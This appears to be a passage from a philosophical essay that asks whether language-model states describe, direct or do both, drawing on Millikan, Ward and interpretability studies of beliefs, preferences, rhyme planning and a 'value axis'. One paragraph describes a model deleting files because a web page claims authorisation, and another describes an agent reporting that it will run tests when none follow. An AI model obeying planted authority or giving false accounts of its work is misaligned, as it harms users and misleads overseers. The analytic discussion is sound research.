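| Probabilities of "tests", "build" and "script" | Average loss as a forecast of human text | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.16 bits | 0.70 |
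| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.01 bits | 0.98 |

The second distribution is a worse forecast but earns more reward. In practice, developers often penalise large departures from the pretrained probabilities, so the result is a compromise. Answers are usually scored at the end, so training can make "tests" more probable because of what writing it led to, such as running the tests and finding a bug. The distribution now exists partly because of its effects through the sampler, so it arguably has a directive function even if functions come only from training.

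Whether the distribution still describes anything is less clear. Running the tests is useful only if there are tests to run and the code has changed, and the distribution might describe conditions like these. But it can lead to success in so many different situations that the only condition they share may be that the favoured token would do well. That description is as uninformative as "this would be good for me", which risked being attributed to every desire. By Ward's test, the distribution is also a poor candidate for a directive, because it leads to a token in only one way, through the sampler, and so looks like a trigger. A state earlier in the network would be a better candidate if it led the system to run the tests whichever words the sampler picked.

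### Sentences in prompts and in agents' output

Developers often begin a prompt with "You are a helpful assistant". Millikan's treatment of declaratives that also prescribe fits this sentence well, although extending it to prompts is again an inference from her cases. For a model that has only been pretrained, the sentence is evidence about the kind of text it appears in. It makes helpful replies more probable because such descriptions tend to come before them in human writing, and it needs no directive function to have this effect. Reward training can give it a directive function if raters score replies partly by how well they fit the prompt. Developers then keep writing the sentence because models comply with it, and training has adapted the models to comply. This kind of mutual adjustment between producer and consumer gives a public form its function.

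The sentence also resembles "The meeting is adjourned", because a developer is entitled to assign the model a role and does so by writing the words. If the model then gives useless replies, the role still stands, as the adjournment did, but the expectation of help was false and the directive has failed. A model working on a task might also read the line "You are authorised to delete these files" on a web page. This line is like the homeowner's notice about the closed road. If its writer was copying the form of genuine authorisations, it both describes and directs, and the description is false. A model that deletes the files has followed the directive without checking the writer's authority.

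"I will now run the tests" is a more complicated case when written by an agent, a model connected to software that can carry out its commands. The command that follows the sentence is what runs the tests, and it is closer to the chess player's "I move my queen to Q5", because producing the words performs the act. For a human reader, the sentence has the ordinary function of creating a true expectation. It also becomes part of the model's own input, where it can make the command more probable. If training preserved the sentence because writing it led to running the tests and so to better scores, then it also directs the agent's next steps, with the same content in both roles, like Millikan's intention to spend June in Paris. If training preserved it because raters found it reassuring, it may only describe, and the description is false whenever no tests follow.

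An experimenter could change "tests" to "build" in the agent's text and see whether the next command changes too. If it does, the sentence has an effect, but this doesn't show that the effect is its function. The experimenter could also make the first command fail, for example by removing a package that the tests need. An agent that installs the package and tries again is pursuing the outcome in a different way, as Ward requires of a directive. The directive might still be an activation that produced both the sentence and the commands, or it might belong to the whole loop of model, text and software. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open which of these parts has the content in an agent.

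## What experiments on internal states show about beliefs, goals and mixed states

An activation that leads an agent to run its tests could be a goal that works with a separate belief about the code, or it could both describe the code and direct the agent to test it. Researchers have looked inside models for states resembling beliefs, desires and intentions, but they don't use Millikan's mixed category, so the answers below to the three questions are inferences from their results.

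### Belief-like states

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) sets out Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. Accuracy requires the state to be right where we would expect the model to be right. Coherence requires it to fit with the model's other beliefs, so a model that represents a statement as true must represent its negation as false. Uniformity requires the same kind of state to occur across topics, and use requires the state to help produce the model's output. Some early probes learned to sort true from false affirmative sentences but couldn't sort sentences containing "not".

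Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. Their probes distinguished true from false statements well in large models, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across topics, but coherence was only moderate. These results support the view that the models have descriptive states, but they don't show that those states are beliefs. A hen's call can also be accurate and guide behaviour, but a belief must also be able to serve different goals.

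Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of events listed on a prediction market, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. For example, if a model gives an event 60% and the market gives it 70%, the model should bet against the event, because a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 70 cents but is worth only 60 cents to the model. Each model bet on the side favored by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

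The prompt also told the models that the market was fair, which gave them a reason to move their estimates toward the market's. A model that fully adopted the market's estimate of 70% would have no reason to prefer either side of the bet. But each model's bets mostly went the same way under two different rules for valuing money, so something stable other than the stated probability was guiding them.

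Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more consistency in the most capable models. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, with varying stakes. From some of the answers they inferred a single degree of belief, z, for each case and used it to predict the others. For decisions with stated stakes, they used this equation:

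logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), α and β are fitted constants, and τ is the probability above which acting is worthwhile. If missing a disease is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, τ is 1/3, so a model with z = 0.4 should test the patient. If the two mistakes are equally bad, τ is 1/2 and it shouldn't. For the most capable models, the equation predicted decisions well even in a domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. Weaker models' decisions were much less predictable.

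This is better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy, because the same estimate leads to different actions when the penalties change. The umbrella belief works the same way, whereas a PPR has no separate τ. However, the evidence is behavioural and doesn't show which activations carry z.

### Preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a state that represents how favourable a task is to the model. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks at a time, calculated a score for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Steering the activations for the two tasks in opposite directions moved Gemma's chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about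 99%. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen.

The state also changes with the role the model is playing. Gemma's scores are normally higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but the order reverses when a prompt gives the model an evil persona. When Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on a separate program's encoding of the same conversations, that probe's scores didn't reverse. This suggests that the state is more than a record of what the task is about.

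In Gemma, the state directs a choice without a further goal, because the model only has to favour the higher score. It is less clear what the state describes. It might describe the task as suiting the current role, since choosing by the score may work only if the task does, but that description is close to the uninformative "this would be good for me". The state resembles the perception of an opportunity more than a standing desire, which should also lead the model to look for such a task when nobody offers one, or to remove an obstacle to it. Choices between two listed tasks can't show whether it would. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act.

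### Task states and planned words

Iwan Williams compares two kinds of language model state with human intentions in *Intention-like representations in language models?* (abstract on PhilPeople), and explains the comparison in an interview, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* (AITEC Philosophy Podcast). He looks for five properties of intentions: they direct behaviour, can concern the distant future, can be abstract (such as the intention to find a well-paid job), involve commitment (they settle on one option and resist reconsideration), and feed into further planning.

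The first kind of state is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues discovered. If a prompt lists rich–poor, young–old and big–small and then gives "up", a model continues with "down". The researchers extracted a vector that helps the model produce the opposite. When they added it to the model's activations for the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

Function vectors may be the closest thing in a language model to the hen's call. Examples of opposites, for instance, normally activate one such vector. The vector describes the pattern, because answering with an opposite is right only if the examples are opposites. It also makes the model continue the pattern, apparently without a separate goal. It arguably passes Ward's test too, since it brings about one outcome, an opposite, through different words. It would look more like a belief if the model could also use it just to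 tell someone that the examples are opposites.

The second kind comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or only when it reached the last word, the researchers replaced parts of the network with components that behave similarly but are easier to interpret, and examined the features, or simple representations, that these components use. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put "green" in its place, the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this doesn't rhyme.

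The feature therefore shapes the whole line, but Ward's test is whether it can produce the same ending in different ways. A researcher could keep "rabbit" active, force the line to begin with words other than "His hunger", and see whether it still ends in "rabbit". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, come close to this test with Gemma-3-27B. They copied the activation at the line break from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another, then had the model write 20 second lines for each pair of poems. At the most effective layer, 63% of the lines ended with the copied rhyme. The model chose its words partly at random, so these lines probably differed in wording. If so, one state produced the same rhyme through different wordings, and a state copied from a different poem would produce a different rhyme, as Ward requires of a directive.

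The result doesn't hold for any of the other models Ma and Rui tested, which came from three families and had up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but changing that activation changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The others relied on the last word of the first line. Their activations at the line break carry information about the rhyme, but nothing seems to use it, so on Millikan's account they neither describe nor direct.

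Findings also differ on how early the rhyme takes effect. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found that steering at the end of the first line changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with 1 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models do little planning at the start of the second line and start using the rhyme near its end. In that case, the stored rhyme may be a description that the model uses when it has to produce the last word, as a person recalls where the umbrella is when it rains.

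Claude's "rabbit" feature could be an intention in Millikan's sense, which both directs an action and describes what will happen. It directs the line toward "rabbit", and the model also chooses "starving" to fit that ending as if it were settled, much as the woman going to Paris plans around her trip. If so, the model should also use the feature when asked how the line will end, and suppressing the feature should change the answer.

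Williams's verdict is mixed. He finds fairly good evidence of abstraction, planning and reach into the future, although the evidence Friedman and Duede cite from him shows a reach of only ten or so tokens. Whether these states direct in the full sense depends partly on whether training selected them for their effects. The evidence is weakest for commitment, because rival endings also influence the line. For example, a line that will end in "hat" may also be shaped by "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B open while they pursue Plan A. Their reply is fair if "cat" is a fallback, but the model may not have selected either ending. Blocking "hat" halfway through the line would help distinguish these cases, since a fallback should then take over smoothly.

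### A state that tracks success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a state in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the point where the paragraph met the rule from the average after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

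The axis also worked on mathematics and programming. Qwen's position on it was lower in solutions where the model corrected itself, and dropped sharply just before the correction. It was usually higher for correct code than for code with the lines shuffled. Steering the model upward made it correct itself less often and write fewer comments in its code, and steering it downward had the opposite effects.

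This makes the value axis a good candidate for a mixed state. Persisting and leaving out explanations both work well only if the approach is sound, so a high value describes the approach as sound. A high value also makes the model carry on, and a low one makes it reconsider, apparently without a separate goal deciding between them. Ward's test is harder to apply because Jiang and colleagues detected self-correction by phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". A low value is a directive if it gets the model to change a failing method in whatever way the problem allows, but a trigger if it only makes the model write "Wait". Blocking those phrases would help show which it is.

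However, the model may be able to use the description without the directive. Steering upward along the value axis made the model answer "yes" more often when Jiang and colleagues asked whether its answer was correct, and less often when they asked whether it was incorrect. The effect depended on the question, much as a belief's effect depends on the believer's goal. If the model can report that an approach is failing while still pursuing it, the value axis isn't a PPR in the strict sense.

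A single direction can also combine two states. Suppose moving along direction a changes the model's reports of confidence and moving along direction b changes how often it corrects itself. If activations along both directions are high whenever things go well, subtracting bad cases from good ones gives something like v = a + b. Steering along v then changes both kinds of behaviour even though the states are separate. To rule this out, researchers would need to try splitting v and check whether one part affects only the reports. Jiang and colleagues accept that their axis may include components specific to how they built it.

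The axis doesn't seem to measure desirability. Raising the value of an option in the user's prompt didn't make Qwen choose it more often, whereas similar steering in the study by Gilg and colleagues almost completely controlled Gemma's choice. The two studies used different models, but the Qwen study seems to have found an estimate of the model's own progress, and the Gemma study a preference among options.

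### One axis for approval and agreement

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) recorded activations while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported or opposed value statements, such as that abortion should be legal. The main axis of variation in these activations correlated with the model's choices at 0.89. It also tracked the model's agreement with factual claims. When the model judged which of two letters comes first in the alphabet, its positions on this axis correlated at 0.995 with those on an axis derived from the letter judgments alone. Any two axes that cleanly separate the same true and false statements will give similar positions, so this correlation is less impressive than it looks.

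Steering experiments provide stronger evidence. When Lu and colleagues steered the model toward a wrong answer, it often generated false arguments for that answer. For example, to support the answer that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, its output stated that i comes before h. Stronger steering against the truth made such arguments more likely in all eight models they tested.

This could be a state in which "true" and "good" are not yet distinct. But every task required a verdict, and Lu and colleagues built the axis from the last token before the answer, so the axis may only represent readiness to agree. It does well on Ward's test as a directive to endorse a claim, because the model reaches the same verdict through different arguments. It does less well as a description, because endorsing a moral view is right for different reasons than endorsing a fact about the alphabet, and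 the only condition they share may be that agreement is appropriate. In smaller models, the axis also matched the model's answers better than it matched the truth.

### A description that does not lead to action

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions ended with the same words, and only an earlier clause showed which the person wanted. Probes identified the wish perfectly in six models. Yet when the person wanted recognition, three of the models acted on that wish only 57–65% of the time and otherwise offered feedback. Steering raised the figure to 85–98%.

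In these three models, representing the user's wish is often not enough to make the model act on it. A description would behave this way, because it leads to action only when combined with a goal, such as giving people the kind of reply they want. Layer results from one model also support this reading. The probe worked best at layer 24, but steering there along the difference between the two cases didn't produce the right replies, while steering along a different direction at layer 30 did. Kwon didn't test whether the change of layer or of direction mattered, so the two directions may still belong to one state. The other three models respected the wish 82–93% of the time without steering, so this gap between representing the wish and acting on it may not be typical.

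### What a mixed state would support

If the value axis is a mixed state, it doesn't support saying that Qwen believes its proof is failing or that it wants to fix it. A model that believed its proof was failing could use that information for whatever it was trying to do, such as warning the user, asking for help or moving on to an easier problem. If it wanted a correct proof, it would keep that aim when one method failed and use what it knew to choose another. A PPR joins one condition to one response, so it can make the model reconsider at the right moment without making the information available for other purposes or the aim available in other circumstances.

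This also affects how to read the four criteria for belief. A mixed state can be accurate and useful, and it can occur across many subjects, as the value axis seems to, so researchers need to ask whether the model can use the state differently when its goal changes. Smolin and Wilder tested this by changing the penalties for mistakes, though they didn't look for the state itself.

A model that has a mixed state in one place could still have beliefs or goals elsewhere. Millikan thinks people have all three kinds of state, and a network with many layers could too. It could track its progress on a proof with a mixed state while representing the facts of a medical case in a form it could use for any goal. But the evidence comes from different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them has this combination.

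### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede object that researchers can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions by finding a state with the right features in a few experiments, and have to observe how the model behaves across many situations. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides action and is fairly coherent, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. But it changes with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish acceptance from belief.

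The objection applies to most of the experiments above. Steering experiments do measure behaviour, but usually in a narrow range of tasks. The betting results also show that a model's stated probabilities can be poor predictors of what it will do in a new situation.

The best reply is that behaviour alone can't settle the question either. A chick with a PPR would run to the hen in the same way as a chick with a belief about food and a constant desire to eat. Testing them in more situations would help, since the second chick might use its belief differently when it wasn't hungry. But if the belief and the desire always occurred together, only an intervention that changed one without changing the other would show they were separate. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal states can contribute, though they don't expect it to be the largest part of the answer. Their objection is therefore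 a reason to repeat the interventions under different goals and stakes. For the value axis, a researcher could tell Qwen in one condition to fix any failing solution and in another to finish it regardless and rate its quality. If the state works like a belief, lowering the value should lower the rating in the second condition. If the state is a PPR, lowering the value should make the model backtrack in both conditions.
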